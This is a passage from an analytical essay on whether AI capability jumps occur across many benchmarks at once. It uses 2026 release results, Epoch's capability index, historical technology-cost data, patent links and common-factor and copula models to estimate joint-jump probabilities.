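| Simulated robotics | RoboDojo Sim | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% | +1.58 | +1.05 |
| Reading charts | Chartography | 44.8% | 72.5% | 73.4% | +1.22 | +0.05 |
| Remote work projects | Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% | +1.17 | +0.96 |
| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 68.1% | 74.6% | +0.97 | +0.32 |
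| Cybersecurity | CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% | +0.87 | +0.68 |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 31.4% | 53.9% | 51.4% | +0.84 | −0.10 |
| Searching for information | WANDR | 68.7% | 72.3% | 82.1% | +0.74 | +0.56 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% | +0.69 | +0.43 |
| Coding | FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | 65.5% | 69.9% | +0.59 | +0.20 |
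| Using a computer | OSWorld 2.1 | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Protein design | Binder design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% | +0.41 | +0.18 |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% | +0.41 | +0.32 |
| Office projects | AA-Briefcase rubric | 61.5% | 61.8% | 66.1% | +0.20 | +0.19 |

The gains over Fable 5.1 are broad. All 14 scores rose, by an average of 0.78 (standard deviation 0.36), and 13 rose by more than 0.3. But Fable 5.1 was not the best model available. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, so some of these gains only brought Anthropic level with its competitors.

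The average gain falls by more than half, to 0.37, when measured against the best other model on each test, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Thirteen of the 14 gains are still positive, but only seven exceed 0.3, and robotics and remote work account for almost two fifths of the total. Chart reading had the second-largest gain over Fable 5.1 but little gain over the best other model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which had already scored 72.5%. Anthropic's models have closed gaps before. Epoch AI found that earlier Claude models were further below their general level in mathematics, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one ECI point of it.

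We can use the ECI's formula to estimate how many of the frontier gains were surprises. At 14 points a year, the 67 days between Astra and Fable 5.2 should have added 2.6 points. That implies a log-odds gain of 0.5 on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 0.2 on one as shallow as WeirdML. The average frontier gain was 0.37, which is between the two. Only robotics, remote work, CVE Rediscovery and WANDR gained more than the 0.5 expected on the steeper benchmark.

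This calculation is rough because the slopes of most of these tests are unknown. Taking the highest of several scores also tends to select models that got lucky on a particular test, which makes the frontier gains look slightly too small.

Anthropic's choice of tests could have the opposite effect, and the table contains no separate test of mathematics or creative writing. Anthropic also ran the robotics test itself. Most scores come from each model's highest effort setting, which uses the most computation per task, but Gemini 4 Carbon ran FrontierCode at medium effort. Fable 5.2 took the Remote Labor Index at high effort instead of maximum, so the table could understate its gain there.

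*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that the model improved even on robot tasks it was not explicitly trained on. It also did better on RoboDojo than most systems designed specifically for robot control. These results would be important evidence of breadth if outsiders confirmed them, because robotics is far from the programming and mathematics behind the acceleration of 2024. However, Fable 5.2 may control robots partly by writing code.

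Which model leads on office projects depends on the scoring method. Fable 5.2 has the highest rubric score on AA-Briefcase, where graders check the work against a list of requirements. In head-to-head comparisons, Opus 5.5 is still slightly ahead, with 1,800 Elo points to Fable's 1,785. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 also kept its lead on GDPval-AA, another test in which a judge evaluates the finished work. o1 and Astra also improved more at solving problems than at writing or presentation.

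Hands-on trials cover tasks that aren't in the table. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Mollick describes asking the model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. It worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick concludes that the model is still well behind people in some important areas. The trials suggest a wide range of ability, but without the same trials on an earlier model, we can't tell which abilities jumped.

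### Another release eight days later

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, having trained it to produce better slides, spreadsheets and documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model's pass rate on legal assignments was more than twice that of Fable 5.2. The model scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, 6.2 points higher on OpenAI's own test of professional projects, and 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks.

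A count of large gains in the last quarter of 2026 would include the best results from both companies. Fable 5.2 contributes large gains in robotics and remote work, and GPT-6.2 Astra may add one in legal work. Jumps in different domains can therefore occur in the same quarter even if no single model accounts for all of them.

These figures need the same caution as Anthropic's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113. The leaderboard excluded the other nine because a fallback model had been used on them.

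### How far the index is above trend

Bogaart and colleagues give ECI scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Fable 5.2 in the same edition. The trend implied a rise of 2.6 points between the two releases, so the actual rise of 5 points exceeded the trend by 2.4 points, or about two months of progress. Because the scores are rounded, the true rise could be from 4 to 6 points, which would be one to three months of progress above the trend. The uncertainty in each model's score widens that range.

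Whether a gain counts as a jump also depends on the starting point. Fable 5.2 is five to six months ahead of the trend from GPT-5, but Astra had already gained 3.4 of those months. With a three-month threshold, Fable 5.2 counts as a jump if the forecaster starts from GPT-5 but not from Astra. Bogaart and colleagues say Fable 5.2's score is above the trend that held before Astra, but they also call it "just one data point".

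Combining scores from different editions would add another error. Epoch AI's switch to the Bayesian method alone moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, which is nearly half the size of the surprise between Astra and Fable 5.2.

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers a longer period and includes the company's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

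Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to the company catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the increase. Catching up can raise one company's scores in many domains while every frontier metric stays on trend, but a surge in spending can push the frontier above trend in several domains at once.

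## What other technologies show about joint jumps

AI has had few major releases, but records of other technologies go back decades and sometimes centuries. These records provide evidence on whether surprises in different technologies tend to coincide, and on how many measures of a technology move when it jumps.

### Technology costs as random walks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to DNA sequencing and beer. They treat the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift:

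y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the log cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change and n_t is that year's surprise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation K. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year, and a typical surprise moves it about 15% up or down.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from each past year, using the previous five yearly changes to estimate the trend and looking up to 20 years ahead. If m is the number of yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error should be K²(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from future surprises adding up, and the second from error in the estimated trend. For solar panels five years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (5 + 5), which gives a standard deviation of 0.47, or a factor of 1.6 in cost. The actual squared errors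 were about twice as large as predicted, which the researchers could match by letting part of each year's surprise carry over into the next.

The formula describes one technology at a time, so it needs no assumption about the others. Farmer and Lafond do assume that technologies are independent when they check the model against simulated histories, in which they draw each technology's surprises separately. They also assume it when they calculate the chance that solar panels will become cheaper than a hypothetical rival that costs a third as much in 2013 and does not improve on average.

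If the rival technology's cost is as volatile as solar's and the surprises in the two costs are uncorrelated, the formula gives solar a 66% chance of being cheaper in 2030. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be 72%, because shared surprises partly cancel out when the two costs are compared. Correlation therefore makes it easier to predict which technology will be cheaper, even though it makes joint jumps more common.

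### What pooling does to the errors

Many of the cost series have only 15 or 20 data points, so Farmer and Lafond divide each forecast error by its expected size and pool the results from 6,391 forecasts. If the technologies share shocks, the pooled errors are still right on average but less precise than they look.

Suppose all 53 series covered the same years and every pair of surprises had a correlation of 0.3. The average error would then be as reliable as an average over about three independent technologies, since 53/(1 + 52 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2. For the average squared error, the relevant correlation is 0.3², or 0.09, which makes it as reliable as an average over about nine independent technologies. Pooling is therefore better at measuring how large surprises are than at showing whether forecasts were too optimistic overall.

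We can't learn much from the data about how often surprises coincide, because the researchers tried to avoid series that move together. Farmer and Lafond removed technologies that were too similar. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 51 of the same technologies and describes the selection as a way to minimise correlations. That makes sense for pooling, but it removes some of the evidence that would be useful for forecasting joint jumps.

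Some of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample still overlap. They class 39 of the 53 as chemicals, a group that includes metals, and two of those 39 series are for low-density polyethylene. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil shock, which raised raw material costs for much of the chemical industry at once. The results changed little when Farmer and Lafond dropped half the technologies at random, but this doesn't rule out shared shocks, which would also affect the remaining half.

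Lafond and colleagues use a different trend, Wright's law or the experience curve, in which cost falls by a constant percentage (about 23% for solar panels) each time cumulative production doubles. Their tests assume future production is known, so a recession that cut production in many industries would not count as a surprise.

This omission probably matters little, because cumulative production changes slowly. In one of their simulations, production grows about 10% a year with yearly surprises of about 10%, but the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 percentage points. This variation moves the cost by less than 1%, while the other surprises move it by 10%. If Wright's law holds, joint surprises in cost are more likely to come from shared inputs or inventions than from a brief fall in production.

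### Correlated technologies in a portfolio

*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) considers how to divide production between two technologies that both get cheaper with experience, but unpredictably. Concentrating on one makes it improve faster, while using both protects against a bad surprise in either. Most of the analysis assumes that the two technologies' surprises are independent.

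In one variation of Way and colleagues' model, the same innovations can reduce the costs of both technologies, so the surprises are correlated. Spreading production across both then gives less protection, and the best portfolio concentrates more on one. For example, if two equal costs each have a standard deviation of 20%, the cost of an even split has a standard deviation of 14% when they are independent and 18% when their correlation is 0.6. Way and colleagues chose the correlations to illustrate the effect, so their results don't show how correlated real technologies are.

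Their model also has an effect that works against joint progress. Total demand is fixed, so when one technology gains more production experience, the other gains less. Training runs and experiments trade off similarly when they compete for a fixed supply of chips.

### Progress in linked patent classes

Patents provide more direct evidence that progress in different fields is related. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used 9.83 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, sorted into about 650 classes. They compared the growth in each class's patents with the average growth in the other classes it cites, weighted by how often it cites them. For example, if 60% of a class's citations to other classes go to one growing 10% and 40% go to one growing 5%, the weighted average is 8%.

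Classes that cited fast-growing fields tended to grow fast too. When the researchers redirected the citations at random 1,000 times, the average correlation was close to zero. With the real citations, the correlation was clear for one-year growth and stronger for five- and ten-year growth.

Pichler and colleagues explain this with a model in which research in each field builds on knowledge from the others. In one example, two technologies each draw half their knowledge from the other, and research effort grows 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second. Knowledge then grows 2.75% a year in the first and 4.25% in the second. If research growth in the first doubles to 4%, its knowledge growth rises by 1.5 percentage points to 4.25%. Knowledge growth in the second rises by a third as much, to 4.75%, even though its own research effort grows no faster.

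The researchers also tested whether these links improve forecasts. They fitted the model to data up to 2002 and predicted patent numbers from 2003 to 2017. Compared with forecasts that treated each class separately, the average percentage error fell by 28 points when the model was given the linked classes' future growth rates, and by 20 points when it wasn't. But for the first year ahead, the error fell by only about 3 points, even with those growth rates. The links therefore help much more with predicting growth over several years than with predicting joint surprises in a single year.

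Each patent class's growth includes its trend, so the correlations in the patent data don't isolate surprises. A shared cause, such as a boom in electronics, could also raise patenting in two linked fields without either helping the other. More patents don't necessarily mean lower costs or better performance.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of links between technologies, because they partly reflect patent law and examination procedures. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) instead finds links by comparing the text of 6.5 million patent abstracts. This avoids the problem with citations but still measures patenting rather than how well the technologies perform.

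### How many measures moved in past jumps

AI Impacts traces the 88 discontinuities in its historical study to 63 events. Since there are 25 more discontinuities than events, at most 25 events appeared in more than one trend, and at least 38 appeared in only one. Ten events produced the 14 largest and clearest discontinuities, so at least six of the ten produced only one of them.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, completed in 1858, sped up messages but not passengers or goods, which still had to go by ship. It failed after about three weeks. Before it, messages had crossed the ocean only as fast as the ships carrying them. AI Impacts' *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* lists the cable under the speed of sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic. Passenger travel had at least seven discontinuities of its own, none of which a telegraph could have caused.

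The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched the same year, raised several measures of ship size. AI Impacts lists it under trends in ship size, which can mean length, tonnage (a measure of capacity) or displacement (the weight of water the hull pushes aside). According to a researcher's notes titled *Discontinuous Progress*, the first longer ship appeared in 1899 and had a smaller tonnage. The *Great Eastern* never held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and because the other measures all describe size, a forecaster who groups similar metrics would count them once.

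In 1866 the *Great Eastern* laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable, which is also among the ten events. It was the only ship that could carry the whole cable. A jump in ship size therefore helped cause a jump in communication eight years later. Counting only jumps that happened in the same year would miss this link. One example can't show how often this happens, but it fits the patent evidence that progress takes time to spread.

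An important invention may produce no jump in the outcome people care about most. AI Impacts found that penicillin caused no discontinuity of more than ten years in US deaths from syphilis.

The choice of trends limits what we can infer from the count. AI Impacts collected 38 trends from 21 case studies, fewer than two per case, so most events had little chance of appearing in several trends. This makes jumps look narrower than they were. But it also looked for trends likely to contain large jumps, and may have left out measures that stayed on trend, which would make jumps look broader. We can't tell which effect is larger.

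According to a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, 32% of the strongest candidates turned out to be large, robust discontinuities, which is weak evidence about technologies in general. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, lead researcher Katja Grace writes that she would not be surprised if one or two of the ten discontinuities on the list changed, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

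### From separate technologies to AI benchmarks

Different technologies are affected by the same interest rates and share raw materials and some scientific knowledge, but a better way to make polyethylene doesn't improve memory chips. AI benchmarks have much more in common because developers run the same model on many of them. A new model can change scores in mathematics, coding and law on the day it comes out, while progress in one patent class may take years to affect another. Surprises on different benchmarks should therefore be more strongly correlated than surprises in the costs of different technologies, and coincide more closely in time.

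Training compute and algorithmic efficiency are more like linked technologies, because progress in one can take a year or more to help the other. The patent evidence is therefore more relevant to them than to two benchmarks that test the same model.

Scores from the same model don't always rise together. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than earlier ships but wasn't the fastest, and Liu and colleagues found that training a model on one simulated environment made it worse in others. The historical record supports a higher correlation for benchmarks than for separate technologies, but it doesn't give a figure.

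Data on other technologies give a rough idea of how large surprises might be. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger surprises, with K, the typical yearly surprise in log cost, roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log cost. If this held for algorithmic efficiency growing sixfold a year, the improvement would be 1.79 (the natural log of 6) and K would be about 1.4. A typical yearly surprise would then be a factor of four, or about nine months of progress, which is twice the spread assumed in the earlier example of effective compute.

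With surprises that large, algorithmic efficiency would pass a three-month threshold in more than a third of years and a one-year threshold in about a tenth. This extrapolates well beyond the data, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set, improved only about half as fast as algorithmic efficiency on the log scale. But if the extrapolation is even roughly right, three-month jumps in algorithmic efficiency would be ordinary.

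## Calculating a joint probability from a common factor

The evidence suggests that surprises in AI metrics are positively correlated, but it isn't enough to estimate the correlation precisely. A forecaster can still assume a value and calculate the probability that many metrics would jump together. The inputs below (the 5% chances, the correlations and the effects of a new training method) are illustrations, not forecasts.

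### One shared shock

The calculation comes from banking. Vasicek (2002) used it in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* to find the chance that many borrowers default together because they depend on the same economy.

For AI metrics, divide each surprise by its standard deviation, so that all of them are on the same scale, and write the surprise in metric i as

xᵢ = √ρ · z + √(1−ρ) · eᵢ.

Here z is a shock shared by all the metrics and eᵢ is noise that affects only metric i. All of these are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each surprise has a loading of √ρ on the shared shock, so any two surprises have a correlation of √ρ × √ρ = ρ.

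Let Φ(x) be the chance that a standard normal quantity is below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. A metric with a 5% chance of a jump jumps when its surprise exceeds −Φ⁻¹(0.05), or 1.645. Once we know the shared shock, the metric's own noise has to supply the rest, so the chance of a jump is

q(z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ·z) / √(1−ρ)).

Vasicek's version has a minus sign before the shared term because a default happens when a borrower's assets fall.

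With p = 5% and ρ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Φ(z − 2.326). Each metric has a 1% chance of a jump when z is 0, 9% when it is 1, 37% when it is 2 and 75% when it is 3. For a given z, the metrics are independent, so the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of them jump. Averaging this chance over all values of z, weighted by how likely each value is, gives the overall probability.

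A spreadsheet can do this with z in steps of 0.5, weighting each step by half the height of the bell curve at that point. The table shows the steps that matter for the probability of at least eight jumps out of ten.

| Shared shock z | Weight | Chance that each metric jumps | Chance of at least eight jumps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 20% | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| 2.0 | 2.7% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.020% |
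| 2.5 | 0.88% | 57% | 12% | 0.107% |
| 3.0 | 0.22% | 75% | 52% | 0.116% |
| 3.5 | 0.044% | 88% | 89% | 0.039% |
| 4.0 | 0.007% | 95% | 99% | 0.007% |

The contributions add up to 0.29%, or about once in 340 years. If the metrics were independent, the chance would be about 1.6 in a billion. As a check, averaging q(z) with the same weights over the whole range of z returns the original 5%. A second check is to simulate a million years, each with one shared shock and ten separate noise terms. At least eight metrics should jump in about 2,900 of those years, give or take 50 or so.

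More than three quarters of the 0.29% comes from the rows for shared shocks of 2.5 and 3. Under a normal distribution, shocks above 2.25 occur about once in 80 years, so the result depends mostly on events that no record of AI progress is long enough to contain.

Luck also contributes, because there are only ten metrics. With a very large number of metrics, the separate noises cancel out and the share that jump is q(z). The chance that at least 80% jump is then only 0.08%.

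Vasicek shows that such a distribution can be far from normal. In a large portfolio of loans that each have a 1% chance of default, with a correlation of 0.4, losses have a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the mean by more than 11 standard deviations. For a normal distribution, that threshold would be 3.1 standard deviations.

### A new training method instead of a bell curve

The shared cause could also be a single event. Suppose a new training method arrives in 5% of years, and each metric then has a 60% chance of a jump, independently of the others. The chance that a given year brings both a new method and a jump in a particular metric is then 3%. To keep each metric's total chance at 5%, the other 2% has to come from years without a new method, so the chance of a jump in each of those years is about 2.1%.

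In a year with a new method, the probability that at least eight of the ten metrics jump is 16.7%. Multiplying by the 5% chance of such a year gives 0.84%. Years without a new method add almost nothing to this figure.

| Event | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | New training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 jumps | 31% | 25% | 19% | 23% |
| At least 5 jump | 0.78% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| At least 8 jump | 0.033% | 0.29% | 1.0% | 0.84% |
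| All 10 jump | 0.001% | 0.033% | 0.26% | 0.030% |

Each metric has a 5% chance of a jump in every column, so its chance conditional on the common factor averages 5% across years. The columns differ in how much that conditional chance varies from year to year. In the normal model with ρ = 0.5, it reaches 60% in only 0.5% of years, compared with 5% of years in the training-method model. At least eight jumps are therefore almost three times as likely in the training-method model. The chance that all ten metrics jump is about the same in both models, because the normal model occasionally produces a shock so large that nearly every metric jumps, while a new training method still leaves each metric a 40% chance of not jumping.

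Two models can give each pair of metrics the same chance of jumping together and still differ in how often all ten jump. In the training-method model, any given pair of metrics jumps together in 1.84% of years. A normal model with ρ of about 0.67 matches that rate and has a similar chance of at least eight jumps, 0.9%. But in the normal model all ten jump in about 0.2% of years, roughly seven times as often as in the training-method model.

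The result also depends on how widely the new method works. If the method has a 40% chance of moving each metric, at least eight metrics jump in 0.06% of years. If that chance is 80%, at least eight jump in 3.4% of years. Each metric's overall chance of jumping is 5% in both cases, because the chance in ordinary years changes to compensate. The experiments on transfer between domains are the most relevant evidence for this probability, but their results vary too much to choose between 40% and 80%.

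### Unequal loadings and several factors

Real metrics won't all respond equally to a shared shock. We can give each metric i its own loading λᵢ, replacing √ρ with λᵢ and √(1−ρ) with √(1−λᵢ²). The correlation between two surprises is then the product of their loadings. When z is 2, a metric with a loading of 0.9 has a 64% chance of a jump and one with a loading of 0.3 has a 14% chance, although both have a 5% chance overall. The binomial formula no longer applies, but a computer can add the metrics one at a time and update the probability of each possible number of jumps.

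One shared shock also can't represent an advance that affects only coding. For that, we can add a factor for each domain:

surprise = √0.3 · general shock + √0.4 · domain shock + √0.3 · own noise.

Two coding metrics now have a correlation of 0.7, while a coding metric and a mathematics metric have a correlation of 0.3. If one coding metric jumps, another has a 39% chance of jumping in the same year, but a mathematics metric has only a 14% chance. Using 0.7 for every pair of metrics would therefore overstate the chance of a broad jump. With five metrics in each domain, the chance that all ten jump is between the table's figures for 0.3 and 0.7.

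A one-factor model can sometimes approximate a model with many factors. Vasicek simulated the losses on a real bank's portfolio of 479 loans using 14 common factors, and the one-factor formula fit the tail of the simulated losses reasonably well. This doesn't show that either model matches real defaults. A forecaster who wants to distinguish broad jumps from narrow ones still needs the domain factors.

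### Shocks that last or arrive late

The calculations so far treat each year separately. A dynamic factor model, which economists use to summarise many economic series, lets the common factor carry over from one period to the next. In its simplest form,

fₜ = a · fₜ₋₁ + uₜ and xᵢₜ = λᵢ · fₜ + eᵢₜ,

where fₜ is the common factor in period t, uₜ is the new shock and a is the share of the old factor that remains. If a = 0.5 and the factor is 2 this year, its expected value next year is 1. With the variance of f fixed at 1 and ρ = 0.5, each metric then has a 16% chance of exceeding its original threshold next year, instead of 5%. A forecaster who had updated the trend would count part of that movement as expected.

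The model can also include delays. Suppose a shock to investment affects training compute in the same year and algorithmic efficiency a year later. If each year's shock is independent, the two metrics' surprises are uncorrelated within a single year. Over three years, each metric's total surprise contains three shocks, and the two metrics share two of them, so a correlation that would be 0.5 without the delay is 0.33. A correlation estimated from yearly data therefore can't be used for a longer period without adjustment.

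This flexibility requires more data. With ten metrics, the simple version has ten loadings, ten noise levels and a carry-over rate to estimate, and delays or domain factors add more parameters.

### Estimating the correlation from surprises

To estimate ρ, a forecaster starts with each metric's surprises rather than its levels, measuring them against a trend or forecast that used only earlier data. The forecaster divides each surprise by that metric's usual standard deviation and takes the average across metrics in each period. If the metrics were independent, these averages would stay close to zero. If V is the variance of the averages and n is the number of metrics, then

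ρ = (nV − 1) / (n − 1).

With ten metrics and V = 0.55, for example, ρ is 0.5.

The number of periods limits the precision of the estimated correlation much more than the number of metrics does. If the true correlation is 0.5 and all the assumptions hold, an estimate from ten metrics over ten periods has a standard error of about 0.14, or a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. An unlimited number of metrics would reduce the standard error only to 0.12, because there would still be only ten shared shocks.

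The choice of trend can create a correlation by itself. If several metrics curve upward and a forecaster extends them as straight lines, they will all exceed their forecasts. Often the data don't show which shape is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's time horizons about equally well, but their forecasts are very different. The linear version reaches a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while the quadratic one does so between July 2028 and March 2032 (both 95% intervals).

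Separate measurement errors in each benchmark lower the estimate, while a change that affects many scores, such as a new harness, raises it.

### What the ECI record can tell us

The ECI measures the common factor more directly, because it is meant to measure general capability. In Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, 13 reasoning models had set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Their scores typically differed from the trend line by 1.2 points, or about one month of progress. The model furthest above the line was o1, by 1.6 points, and the furthest below was GPT-5 Pro, by just over 2 points. None of them was far enough above the line to count as a jump under a three-month threshold.

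A forecaster can convert this scatter into a correlation between benchmarks. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a change of 1.2 points in capability moves the log-odds by about 0.25. If the standard deviation of the benchmark's surprises were 0.5, the common factor would account for (0.25/0.5)², or 25%, of their variance, and two such benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.25. The 0.5 is an assumption, but even if it were exact, data from 13 independent models would be consistent with a correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

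The 13 models aren't fully independent. OpenAI made ten of them, and two of those, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, are versions of models already in the series. The records also cover only 21 months, or about seven quarters.

Measurement error makes even the sign of some surprises uncertain. The typical 90% interval is 4.9 points wide, while the typical step from one record to the next is only 2.2 points. Only the step to o1, at 6 points, was larger than the width of the new model's interval. The typical width implies a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.2-point scatter around the line, so measurement error could explain all of the scatter. However, part of the error affects neighbouring models equally and cancels out when we compare them.

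Epoch AI also draws a separate trend line for reasoning models. In September 2024, that line starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. The gap is about four times the typical deviation, but it counts as part of the trend, so it adds nothing to the scatter. A forecaster who estimates ρ only from deviations around the new line therefore leaves out the arrival of reasoning models, the kind of event that might cause a broad jump.

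Epoch AI refits the index periodically, which can also change the surprises later. A shift of one point, like the one from its switch to the Bayesian method, is almost as large as the typical deviation from trend. Forecasters who save the scores they used can separate progress from revisions.

With a Bayesian index, a forecaster can calculate the surprises separately for each draw, or plausible set of scores, and get a range of correlations. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* already does the first part of this for its forecasts. In every draw, it finds the best score so far on each skill and extends that score's recent growth. A forecaster could then compare the surprises across skills to see whether their frontiers depart from trend together. Only three of the four skills would be useful, because the older question-answering skill lacks current frontier results.

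### Uncertainty about the correlation

A forecaster who doesn't know ρ should average the final probability over the plausible values of ρ, rather than calculate it once for the average ρ. Over the range of 0.2 to 0.8 from the ten-period example, the chance of at least eight jumps rises from 0.005% at ρ = 0.2 to 0.29% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.8.

If the three values are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.66%, more than twice the figure for ρ = 0.5. About 85% of it comes from the ρ = 0.8 case. Finding out whether a correlation as high as 0.8 is plausible therefore helps the forecaster much more than deciding whether a low correlation is 0.2 or 0.3.

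If at least eight metrics jumped in one year, the same calculation would raise the probability that ρ is 0.8 from one third to 85%. The forecaster should also consider other explanations, including the training-method model and the possibility that the 5% chances were too low.

### Testing on held-out releases

To test a model of joint jumps, a forecaster can hide every release after a certain date and estimate the trends, loadings and correlations from the data available by then. The model should give a probability for every possible number of jumps in the next period. The forecaster then repeats this for later periods and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual results. This score rewards accurate forecasts and penalises overconfident ones. All the results from one release should be hidden together, because a model fitted to half of them would already reflect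 much of the release's common shock.

A year with three jumps has a probability of 2.7% under the normal model with ρ = 0.5 and 1.0% under independence, so it favours the common factor by more than two to one. A year without a jump is much weaker evidence. Ten such years in a row would favour ρ = 0.7 over ρ = 0.5 by only about two to one, and the training-method model over the normal model with ρ = 0.5 by 1.2 to one.

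Scoring the sizes of all the surprises uses more of the data than counting jumps. This can show whether the metrics move together in ordinary periods, but a model that passes could still be wrong about extreme periods.

The September 2026 edition of the ECI trend allows a small test of its forecast, because Epoch AI published 90% prediction intervals for dates after its last record-setting model. The interval for 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, was 162.0 to 170.8, which includes Astra's score of 169. The interval for 9 November was 164.4 to 173.9, and Fable 5.2's rounded score of 174 is right at the upper edge. If the forecast is well calibrated, a result at least that high should occur about one time in 20.

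That comparison mixes two methods. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes the new version of the index, which Epoch AI's Alexander Barry dates to 4 November, five days before Fable 5.2's release. A one-point shift could move the model clearly inside or outside the interval. Two releases are also too few to judge the intervals, and the test can't check the correlation between metrics because it uses a single index.

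With more releases, a forecaster could check calibration by recording where each result falls in its predicted distribution. If the forecasts are right, results should land in each tenth of the distribution equally often. The developers of the four-skill index did this for benchmark scores and found too many results near the middle, which means their intervals were too wide. But they used scores that had helped to fit the index. They plan a harder test, in which they will fit the index to an older copy of the data and check its forecasts against later releases.

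## Copulas and dependence in the tail

The common-factor calculation assumed that each metric's surprises follow a bell curve and that surprises in different metrics are related as they would be in a joint normal distribution. A copula describes only the dependence between metrics, so a forecaster can use one to change either assumption and keep the other. The choice of copula matters most for rare events, because two copulas with the same correlation can give very different probabilities of extreme surprises in several metrics at once.

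### Sklar's theorem

Let Fᵢ(x) be the chance that the surprise in metric i is at most x. Sklar's theorem states that for any joint distribution F there is a copula C such that

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

If we replace each surprise with its percentile in its own distribution, the copula is the joint distribution of those percentiles. The theorem also works in reverse, so any copula combined with any set of separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution. Textbooks credit the theorem to a 1959 paper by Abe Sklar, although *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)* (2023) points out that Sklar's paper doesn't state it in its modern form.

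For two independent metrics, C(u, v) = uv, so the chance that both stay below their 90th percentiles is 81%. If the metrics always reach the same percentile, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, and the chance is 90%.

A forecaster can fit each metric's distribution to whatever data suit it best and then choose a copula to join the distributions. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, gives a method for simulating company defaults that also works for AI metrics. The forecaster draws correlated normal numbers, converts each to a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the corresponding metric's distribution.

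Suppose one draw gives 1.8 for training compute and 1.3 for a benchmark, which are the 96.4th and 90.3rd percentiles of a standard normal distribution. If surprises in compute follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four months, compute is 7.2 months ahead of trend. If the benchmark's surprises are skewed and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three months, shifted to average zero, the benchmark is 4.0 months ahead. A forecaster who later finds a better distribution for the benchmark can use it without changing anything else. The one-factor calculation is a special case that joins the metrics with a normal copula.

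### Why correlation isn't enough

*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2002) argues that risk managers need to look beyond ordinary correlation, which is a natural measure for normal and similarly shaped distributions but can mislead for skewed quantities. Suppose two metrics always reach the same percentile, and the logarithms of their surprises are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The metrics are as strongly dependent as possible, but their ordinary correlation is only 0.67.

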